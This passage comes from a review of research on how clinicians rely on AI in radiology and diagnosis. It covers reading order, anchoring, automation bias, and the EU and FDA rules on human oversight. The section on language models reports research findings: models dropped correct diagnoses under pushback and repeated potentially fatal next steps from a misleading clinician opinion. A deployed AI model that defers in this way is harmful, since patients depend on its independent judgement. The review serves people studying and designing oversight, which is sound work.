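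A British trial avoids this problem because it compared CAD with a second human reader. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) reported that one reader with CAD caught 198 of 227 cancers and two readers caught 199. Recall rates were 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with two readers. This strongly suggests that CAD had some benefit, though trained readers in a trial may have used it more carefully than busy radiologists in ordinary practice.

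Weak software and drift can also make each other worse, because a missing mark does more harm when the reader depends on the marks. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which readers with CAD were more likely to miss cancers that CAD had missed, and in which a poor CAD system was especially harmful when readers used it concurrently. The evidence suggests that weak software is enough to explain Fenton's results and that altered reading may explain part of Lehman's. Neither study recorded what the radiologists looked at first, so drift alone remains unproven as the cause.

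### Rules on human oversight

Newer products are often approved for concurrent use, so looking at the AI's marks early no longer departs from the approved role. Regulators now worry about whether clinicians still check the AI's output at all.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

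These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. The European Parliament had proposed moving these devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime, but the final law keeps them under both the Act and medical device law.

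Some hospitals may wait even longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the Act's grace period for systems already on the market. In general, an older system comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using software in 2029 that its manufacturer never had to design for Article 14.

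Article 14 clearly rules out an interface that does not let a radiologist overrule the system, but it is much less clear about how to prevent automation bias. A company might hide the output until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, or it might add a paragraph about over-reliance to the training material. The Article does not specify which is required, and it sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues for interfaces that make disagreement easy and require documented confirmation before a recommendation enters the medical record. He also points out that the Act leaves open how the clinician, developer and hospital should share responsibility for harm, which courts will have to address.

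American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA explained the conditions in revised guidance in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, but a program that also analyses the image to produce the findings remains a regulated device. The exemption therefore matters more for programs that work from text, such as those that suggest a diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory results.

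To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and identifying the inputs it needs and any missing or unexpected patient data. It also advises developers to put the most important information first, since too much detail can hinder the review.

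The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because clinicians would not have time to check it. The 2022 guidance included this limit in the condition about what counts as a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has now moved it to the condition about independent review. This makes the reason clearer, since a clinician with ten seconds to act may be unable to use the information on a screen even when it is complete.

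But the guidance is not binding, and it concerns what the software enables clinicians to do. It does not require developers to show that clinicians check the recommendations, although the FDA says some may need usability testing. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians had each case in front of them and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

### How a hospital can detect drift

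Regulators also depend on what happens after a sale, which is difficult to observe. The FDA cited the limitations of postmarket monitoring when it rejected the Harrison.ai petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. A hospital can observe its own readers' behaviour more easily, provided its viewing software records the right events.

If the AI is a second reader, the hospital needs to know when the radiologist opened the images, recorded a first decision and opened the AI's output. The clearest sign of drift from that role is a growing share of cases in which radiologists open the output before recording a decision. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues used part of this method in their experiment. They hid the AI's suggestion behind a button, timed how long each radiologist waited before pressing it and recorded changes to the radiologist's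 classification. If the median wait in a hospital fell from 40 seconds to 4, that would suggest radiologists had stopped reading the four images first.

The same four seconds would not be informative with a concurrent reader, because the radiologist is allowed to open its output at once. The hospital could instead compare the time each radiologist spends on mammograms the AI left unmarked with the time that person spent per mammogram before the AI arrived. A large fall would justify a closer look, but it would not prove that the review was incomplete, since a good tool may save time. Logs also record only what was on the screen, and radiologists who know about the timer can wait before pressing the button.

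The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But it sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so a radiology system's logs may not show when radiologists open the AI's output. A hospital that wants to know this should ask for it to be logged before buying the software.

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, arbiters overruled 96% of the AI's flags. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports a lower rate from Germany. An alert appeared when a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists rejected 2,882 of 3,959 alerts (73%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

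The right dismissal rate depends on how readily the AI raises a flag, how common cancer is and which cases the clinician has already considered, so neither percentage is a target for other hospitals. A hospital learns more from changes in its own rate while the software and the screened population stay the same. A steady fall may mean that radiologists are accepting flags without checking them, and a rate close to 100% may mean that they have stopped taking them seriously.

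The hospital should also count how often clinicians act when the AI has found nothing. In the German study, radiologists asked for further discussion of 8,032 mammograms that the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. If such requests fell sharply at a hospital while the AI stayed the same, its radiologists might be leaving more of the search to the software, even if they kept rejecting its alerts at the same rate.

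To judge whether radiologists were right to overrule the AI, the hospital must follow the women long enough to find cancers that appear later. It could also withhold the AI's output from a small random sample of mammograms and compare how radiologists read with and without it. A service that reads 20,000 mammograms a year and withholds the output from 5% of them would have a sample of 1,000. That is enough to notice a large change in reading time, but at a prevalence of 0.5% the sample would include only about five cancers, far too few to tell whether radiologists are missing more of them.

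## What clinicians are told about the AI

A hospital may tell its radiologists what an AI is for in a training session, a memo or a line on the screen. To isolate the effect of this description, researchers have to vary it while keeping the AI's output and the order of reading the same.

### The missing experiment

An ideal experiment would give two groups of clinicians identical AI output, telling one group that the AI supports their reading and the other that it replaces a colleague's. A search of the medical and computer science literature found no such experiment. Researchers have instead varied whether they praise AI, whether they attribute its advice to a person, and how accurate they say it is. Those studies can show whether people respond to how AI is described, but applying their findings to "second reader" and "replacement" is an extrapolation.

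Some experiments compare roles, but they also change the AI's output. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) describes one in which the AI acted as a recommender, an analyser or a devil's advocate. Participants agreed with the AI and switched to its answer most often when it was a recommender. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Only the recommender gave its answer directly, so participants may have responded to the difference in output rather than to the role.

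The same problem affects *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, in which radiologists read second, after either an AI or another radiologist. The final decision was right in 80.8% of cases when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. But the AI had correctly cleared 71.5% of the healthy women, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, so the first readers differed in the quality of their opinions as well as in whether they were AI or human.

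Outside medicine, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that messages presenting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. The effects on reliance were less clear.

### Videos that praise AI or warn about it

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of what clinicians are told. Their 92 radiologists each graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, which gave 2,760 decisions. The researchers told the radiologists that a real AI would support them, but had made up its 30 grades themselves. Eight of those grades were wrong, six by one grade and two by two grades. Four were too high and four too low.

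The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups in two experiments. The experiment on attitudes had four groups. One watched a video about AI's effectiveness and potential in diagnosis, another watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, a third saw both sides, and the fourth saw no video. The videos featured authorities on medical AI, to resemble how radiologists normally hear about AI. All four groups then received the same images, AI grades and explanations.

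The four groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Across both experiments, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The article doesn't break these percentages down by group. Some of that gap could exist because the breasts with wrong AI grades were harder to assess, and the experiments had no comparison group without AI to test this. But the radiologists' average errors tended to match the AI's in direction and size, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

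The videos may have had some smaller effects. Correct decisions made without opening the AI's grade were rare in the group that saw only praise (a relative frequency of 1%) and in the group that saw only warnings (6%), but more common in the group that saw both (25%). When radiologists looked at a correct grade and still chose one that was too low, 96% of those decisions came from the six groups other than the one that saw only praise, though about 86% would come from those six by chance if all the groups were of equal size. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also looked at many such patterns, and one or two unusual readers could have produced any of them.

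The researchers suggest that the videos had little effect because a general attitude towards AI influences a radiologist less than the images, heatmaps and suggestions in each case. Most participants were used to reading mammograms, but 71% had never used AI or older detection software. Those with more experience of such tools made about the same errors as those with less, although one of the senior radiologists advising the team had expected bad experiences with the older software to make some colleagues distrustful.

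The experiment was also too small to rule out an important effect. Each group had about 13 radiologists, who together made roughly 105 decisions about wrongly graded breasts. With groups of that size, researchers would need a difference of nearly 20 percentage points, such as 28% correct against 47%, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, but decisions by the same radiologist tend to be similar, so the difference would have to be even larger. The article also reports no measure of attitudes after the videos, so the videos may not have changed the radiologists' minds.

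The other experiment tested explanations. One group saw only the AI's grade, a second could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third could open the heatmap and a bar chart. The chart showed how much features such as the shape of a mass or the patient's age had supposedly influenced the grade. Again, the groups' errors did not differ significantly.

The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. So the group with the "full" explanation used little more information than the group with the heatmap. The researchers suspect that radiologists prefer explanations that resemble their own way of reading images. They also warn that radiologists can come to use a heatmap as a shortcut and ignore the rest of the image.

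### The same advice from an AI or a radiologist

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, varied only the supposed source of the advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients using a chest X-ray, a short history and written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, which was correct for six patients and wrong for two.

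Some physicians read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a performance record "on par with experts in the field". For each case, the physicians rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they agreed with the advice, found it useful, trusted it and would consult the source again.

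| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rating points for "human" advice | 0.53 (p = 0.001) | 0.22 (p = 0.17) |
| Effect of the label on diagnostic accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.18) | Not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Improvement with correct rather than wrong advice | 40% | 38% |
| Physicians who made the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28% | 42% |
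| Physicians who rejected the wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists thought less of advice labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no clear difference to their diagnostic accuracy. The physicians in internal and emergency medicine showed no significant difference on either measure, although their accuracy result was close enough to significance that a modest effect remains possible.

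The answer form may have hidden some of the label's effect because it made agreeing easier than disagreeing under both labels. Physicians had to state whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and, if they disagreed, supply another one. They also saw the advice alongside the X-ray, so the study did not measure what they would have concluded without the advice.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, using the same labels and materials but giving only correct advice, half of it with arrows on the X-ray. The difference in ratings disappeared. The 223 physicians were more accurate overall when they believed the advice came from an AI, by about 3% among radiologists and 4% among the others, though neither group's difference was significant on its own. The effect appeared mainly in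 advice without arrows, where the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. With arrows, the odds ratio in the same model was only about 1.2.

All the advice in the follow-up was correct, so "accuracy" was the rate of agreement with it. The AI label may have made physicians slightly more willing to agree, but the experiment could not test whether it would also have made them more willing to accept wrong advice. Radiologists were also more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label, by 0.32 points out of 7. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have valued the AI's agreement more because they assumed it read images differently from a person.

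For correct advice without arrows, physicians rated the AI 4.96 in the first study, where it also made mistakes, and 5.28 in the second, where it made none. Their ratings of the human were nearly identical, at 5.28 and 5.26. Gaube and colleagues take this as a sign that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. But the studies used different physicians and were two years apart, so the errors may not fully explain the AI's lower rating in the first study.

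*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier research, found a similar gap between attitudes and actions. In four of the five studies that measured attitudes, experts found AI less helpful or trusted it less than non-experts did. But seven of the 11 studies that examined actions found no clear link between expertise and following the AI's advice.

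### Saying how accurate the AI is

Neither of these label experiments varied the AI's stated accuracy, although a clinician has better reason to act on a claim about accuracy than on praise. The studies by Gaube and colleagues described both sources as performing as well as experts, and the videos in the mammography experiment discussed AI in general.

Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia and the AI reports pneumonia. If the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it reports pneumonia nine times as often in patients who have it as in those who do not. Assuming the AI's errors are unrelated to the physician's, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. If its sensitivity and specificity are only 70%, the probability rises to 37%. The stated accuracy therefore determines whether she should consider pneumonia more likely than not. But if she had begun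 at 2%, the probability would rise to only 16% with the better AI and 5% with the worse one, so she should still think pneumonia unlikely in both cases.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, participants gave the AI more weight when they believed it was accurate and less when they were confident in their own view. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* cites earlier experiments which also found that information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance on it.

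When people are not told how accurate an AI is, they fall back on their expectations. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with help from an AI. When they did not know its accuracy, their own estimate of it helped determine whether they switched to the AI's guess. Participants might have adjusted their estimates afterwards to justify switching, so the researchers asked other participants for estimates before showing them any of the AI's guesses. These estimates were similar. The participants were not clinicians, who have more training and experience with which to judge a claim about software.

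Clinicians say they want this information. In a survey of Australian dermatologists, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 91% said that knowing an AI's accuracy and performance was essential or highly important for trusting it, and 81% said the same of its intended purpose.

### A second opinion and a safety net

Clinicians often describe AI as a second reader when researchers ask about its role. In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists who had used AI, at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich. Nine wanted it as a second reader to verify their findings. Most doubted that AI could ever fully replace radiologists, partly because a tool built for one task may miss an unexpected finding, such as a rectal cancer on a prostate scan.

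In Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a Thai radiologist said, "AI is like a friend double-checking for me." Another said she would recheck any spot the AI flagged that she had not seen. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, 54% called AI "helpful but supplementary", while 23% called it "transformative and essential".

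Some clinicians settle on this role for the AI through experience. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) followed the introduction of a commercial AI for chest scans at a Brisbane hospital, with 43 interviews before, during and after the rollout. Some clinicians came to use it as a secondary safety check, although inconsistent performance and legal uncertainty continued to limit trust. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the clinicians who found an AI for treatment decisions most useful considered its output as additional evidence alongside their own assessment.

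Clinicians may not use AI as a second reader even when it is called one. Most of the radiologists interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues wanted its output instantly or already on the screen while they read, which would make it a concurrent reader. They also disagreed about how AI would affect their own reading. Seven of the 18 worried about automation bias, usually as a future problem, but one expected AI to make them more alert because they would want to catch its errors. Interviews cannot show which of these effects occurs in practice.

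*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* notes that some breast radiologists would prefer AI to be added to two human readers, although many expect it to replace the second reader.

### When a description might change decisions

A label can lower a clinician's opinion of an AI without changing a diagnosis if the opinion stays high enough. In the first study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians rated even the AI's correct advice well above the middle of the scale, so they may have been willing to follow it despite rating it slightly lower. The researchers also suggest that the ratings may not have reflected the radiologists' actual opinions, or that some radiologists gave answers they considered socially desirable. Physicians may also look for signs that fit a suggested diagnosis once they have read it, whoever they think suggested it.

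A description of an AI can influence clinicians more when they are unsure or when they infer something about its accuracy from the description. A radiologist who hears that an AI will replace a colleague may conclude that it is good enough to work alone, and give its output more weight. The wording of the advice itself may also affect decisions. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which advice that prescribed an action biased decisions more than advice that only described the evidence.

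The AI's assigned role might also change how carefully a radiologist reads without changing her opinion of the AI, because she knows from the role whether a colleague will check her work. The experiments with videos and source labels could not test this, because nobody read the cases after the participants and no patient depended on the result.

A better test would show radiologists the same mammograms and AI marks at the same moment, and change only the sentence about who reads next. The researchers would compare how many unmarked cancers each group found and how many healthy women it recalled. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 60%, they would need about 350 readings of unmarked cancers in each group, or 30 radiologists reading 12 such cancers each. They would need more if each radiologist's results were closely correlated. The radiologists would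 also have to believe the sentence, which is difficult with old mammograms because the patients already have their results.

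## Whether the clinician or the AI reads first

Several experiments have compared clinicians who see the AI's output as soon as they open a case with clinicians who decide before seeing it. Reading order is easier to study than the label given to the AI because researchers can change the order while keeping the AI and the cases the same.

### Where anchoring can enter

Suppose a chest scan shows a harmless scar and a faint nodule. The AI marks the scar and misses the nodule.

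In AI-first reading, the AI works as a concurrent reader:

1. The radiologist opens the scan and sees the mark on the scar. Anchoring can begin here, because she now examines the scar as a suspected tumour and may notice mainly the features that fit.
2. She searches the rest of the lungs. The lack of other marks may lead her to search less thoroughly and miss the nodule.
3. She records her first and only decision.

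In clinician-first reading, the AI is a second reader:

1. The radiologist searches both lungs without marks. The AI's output cannot anchor her yet, although she may search less carefully if she expects the AI to catch what she misses.
2. She records a decision, which can become an anchor of its own.
3. She opens the AI's output. If it contradicts her, she has to reopen a case she considered finished, and she may look for reasons to dismiss the AI.
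4. She keeps or changes her decision.

Anchoring can also affect a language model's answer if the physician types in her own diagnosis before asking for the model's opinion.

### Time and sensitivity in the CAD experiments

Hospitals could use the older CAD software as a second or a concurrent reader. Second reading takes extra time by design. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that several studies found concurrent CAD faster, with only slightly worse performance. It also cautions that few studies have made this comparison for nodules on chest scans, and that their results vary. The studies often compared the two modes on only one task, whereas a radiologist reading a chest scan has to look for much more than nodules.

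In CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, the extra time can improve detection. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection*, experienced readers found 57.5% of patients with polyps unaided and 64.4% after checking CAD's marks. Specificity fell from 91% to 89%, which could be due to chance. Among 200 patients, half of them with polyps, readers would find six or seven more patients with polyps and raise two more false alarms.

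An experienced radiologist needs about 30 minutes on average to read such a scan, according to *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening*. To save time, some researchers have radiologists judge CAD's marks first and then review the scan themselves. *Population screening for colorectal cancer by flexible sigmoidoscopy or CT colonography*, a trial protocol, describes the second step as a rapid search of unmarked areas for larger lesions that CAD missed. The trial's investigators expected this method to be faster than second-reader CAD and equally sensitive. But the rapid search is probably the easiest step for a busy radiologist to cut short.

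A human can also be a concurrent reader. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists read lung screening scans either alone or while able to see which nodules a radiographer had already identified. With the radiographer's help, their average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8% and their reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes, but false positives rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Concurrent reading can therefore be faster and more sensitive than reading alone, but this study did not compare it with second reading.

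### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of reading order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged it with a red triangle if the score was 60% or more.

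Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded all their diagnoses for an X-ray before revealing the output, and could then revise them. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had previously labelled the image reported it. They deliberately included many images on which those radiologists disagreed.

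| | AI first (11 readers) | Clinician first (8 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Flagged critical findings accepted | 67% | 65% |
| Flagged non-critical findings accepted | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| X-rays for which readers called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The AI-first readers accepted more flags, but the evidence is modest (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test). Nearly all of the difference came from findings that did not need immediate care. The researchers suggest that readers put more effort into the critical findings, but they decided to compare critical and non-critical findings only after seeing the main results.

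Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% for AI-first readers, 90% for clinician-first readers and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is not very informative, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a reader who marked everything absent would have scored 93%.

Accepting more flags made so little difference partly because only 52% of the AI's roughly 145 flags were correct. AI-first readers accepted six percentage points more of the flags, or about nine more per reader. If those nine were typical, about five were right and four were wrong, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out.

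The "clearer findings" in the table are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was wrong about them, the AI-first readers were four percentage points less accurate, as one would expect from anchoring. But the standard errors were 2 and 4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. The two groups also accepted nearly the same share of flags on the less difficult findings, which makes it less certain that the flags caused the gap.

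The clinician-first readers revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that initially disagreed with the AI. In the prostate study by Chen and colleagues, radiologists changed 20.4% of theirs.

The veterinary radiologists probably should have changed more of their answers. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and because each finding was a yes-or-no decision, either they or the AI was right in every disagreement. Judged by the earlier radiologists' majority vote, they were wrong on 10% of findings and the AI on 6%. Shared errors count equally in both figures, so the 4-point gap comes from the disagreements. The AI must therefore have been right in disagreements on about 7.5% of findings and the radiologists on about 3.5%. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

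Recording a first opinion did not measurably slow the readers. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, with large differences between individuals. But clinician-first readers rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, while AI-first readers rated it 4.2. Some readers who did not want to use the tool in their jobs complained that it did not fit smoothly into their work.

The AI-first readers may also have taken disagreement with the AI more seriously. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, versus 6% for the clinician-first readers. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could have produced much of this difference.

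### The jump at 60% confidence

The AI marks a finding with a red triangle when its confidence score reaches 60%, but a finding scored 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one scored 59%. If readers used only the X-ray and the score, the share of findings they reported should rise gradually with the score. A sudden jump at 60% suggests that the triangle itself influenced them.

AI-first readers reported 20% of findings with scores from 55% to 59% and 48% of those with scores from 60% to 65%. Clinician-first readers reported 25% and 40%, respectively. After allowing for the gradual rise in reporting as scores increased, Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump at 24 percentage points for AI-first readers and 11 for clinician-first readers.

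The 11-point jump is puzzling because the clinician-first readers made their initial diagnoses without seeing any flags, and then added only 47 flagged findings, about 4% of the roughly 1,160 flags the eight of them saw. Unless most of those 47 had scores just above 60%, something other than the flag must explain part of the jump. For example, findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore probably a better estimate of how much more influence the flag has when it is shown from the start.

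Whoever sets the threshold can influence what radiologists report. If the company lowered the threshold to 50%, a finding with a score of 55% would get a red triangle, and radiologists who see the AI's results first would probably report it more often, even though neither the X-ray nor the score had changed.

### Seventy physicians and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the clinician or the AI go first in diagnosing written cases. They gave 70 American physicians up to six cases in an hour, with help from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. The model listed its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and discussed the differences. Two physicians who did not know the source of each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and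 the proposed next steps.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as Google or PubMed. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. The groups may have differed in size partly because the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five people instead of individuals.

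The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for conventional resources. The adjusted difference between the AI groups was 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of order. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

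There was no separate group without AI, so the 75% is the AI-second group's score on its own first answers. The group's improvement may come partly from looking at a case again, and some participants may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment with a separate control condition, as well as conditions in which AI advice came with the case or after an initial diagnosis. A separate control helps distinguish the benefit of the advice from that of a second look.

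The paper also gives the AI's score when working alone as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All are higher than the average for either group of physicians, but the researchers found no significant difference. They based the AI's score on 30 of its answers and counted only the first three of its seven suggested next steps, although they had not asked it to rank them.

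The AI-second physicians were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). They may have revised more because the AI explained its reasoning and criticised theirs, while the radiologists saw only scores and flags. The physicians also had to state whether they were keeping or changing their answers.

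The AI-first group took 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six AI-second physicians who had not followed the instructions, that group's time rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

### When the AI anchors on the clinician

The two groups in this trial also received different advice, because the AI had the physicians' answers in only one of them. Everett and colleagues instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. They checked a sample of 29 cases from each group to see whether it had done so.

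In the AI-second group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. The figure was only 3% when the researchers compared lists from the AI-first group with physicians' answers that the AI had not seen. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Physicians who took the AI's agreement as confirmation may often have been seeing their own opinions repeated.

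In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem by running 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each with 21 configurations of eight language models. The models received the case alone, with an expert's opinion, or with a misleading opinion that left out the correct diagnosis and proposed poor next steps. The researchers again instructed the models to analyse the case independently.

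The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's opinion than without it. Some of this gain may have come from copying, since the expert's list contained the right answer. With the misleading opinion, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro when set to reason at length.

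Clinicians had judged that some of the misleading next steps could cause a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at the same high setting.

Models that resist bad advice can also resist good advice. Lopez and colleagues had simulated clinicians challenge the models' final diagnoses. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97% of cases and accepted every valid correction. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6% to 7% of cases, but it accepted just over a quarter of valid corrections. Models, like clinicians, can therefore rely too much or too little on the other's advice.

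For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering the clinician's reasoning. The clinician can still make her diagnosis before reading that analysis. Software could store her diagnosis, send the model only the case, and then show her its answer, so that neither opinion influences the other at the start. Another remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. The misleading opinion reduced how often GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and adding that the clinician was unsure eliminated this drop. Software that receives only an X-ray or mammogram does not have this problem, because it never receives the radiologist's opinion.

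### How wrong advice shifts an estimate

Anchoring is easier to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The study shows how much an AI's estimate can shift an expert's, but it doesn't test the order of reading because everyone followed the same sequence.

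The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's unaided estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (weight 0.44). If the expert estimated 20% tumour cells and the AI 40%, the combined estimate would be about 29%, ignoring the model's constant term. If the true figure were 20%, the sample would wrongly appear suitable for some genetic tests that need at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable.

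Giving the AI substantial weight may be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates often improves accuracy. The weight of 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert who made a second estimate without seeing the AI's prediction could still move closer to it if it was accurate, because the estimate and the prediction both depend on what is in the image.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts' estimates fell on the wrong side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert corrected an error because of correct AI advice. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. It would be higher as a share of only the cases in which the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong.

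By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. A hospital that cares only about the threshold could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that cares about the exact percentage.

For half of the images, the experts had only 10 seconds. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct answers both with and without the time limit. But under time pressure, the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, and the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI.

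### Forcing a first judgement

Asking clinicians for their opinion before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Other forms include showing the advice only on request and making people wait for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed that people seldom think through each AI recommendation and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. Explanations may not help if people don't examine them either.

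In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, and people who enjoyed effortful thinking benefited more. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The participants were about 200 people recruited through an online crowdworking platform, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Clinicians have more knowledge to draw on when they make a first judgement, but they may also be more attached to that judgement.

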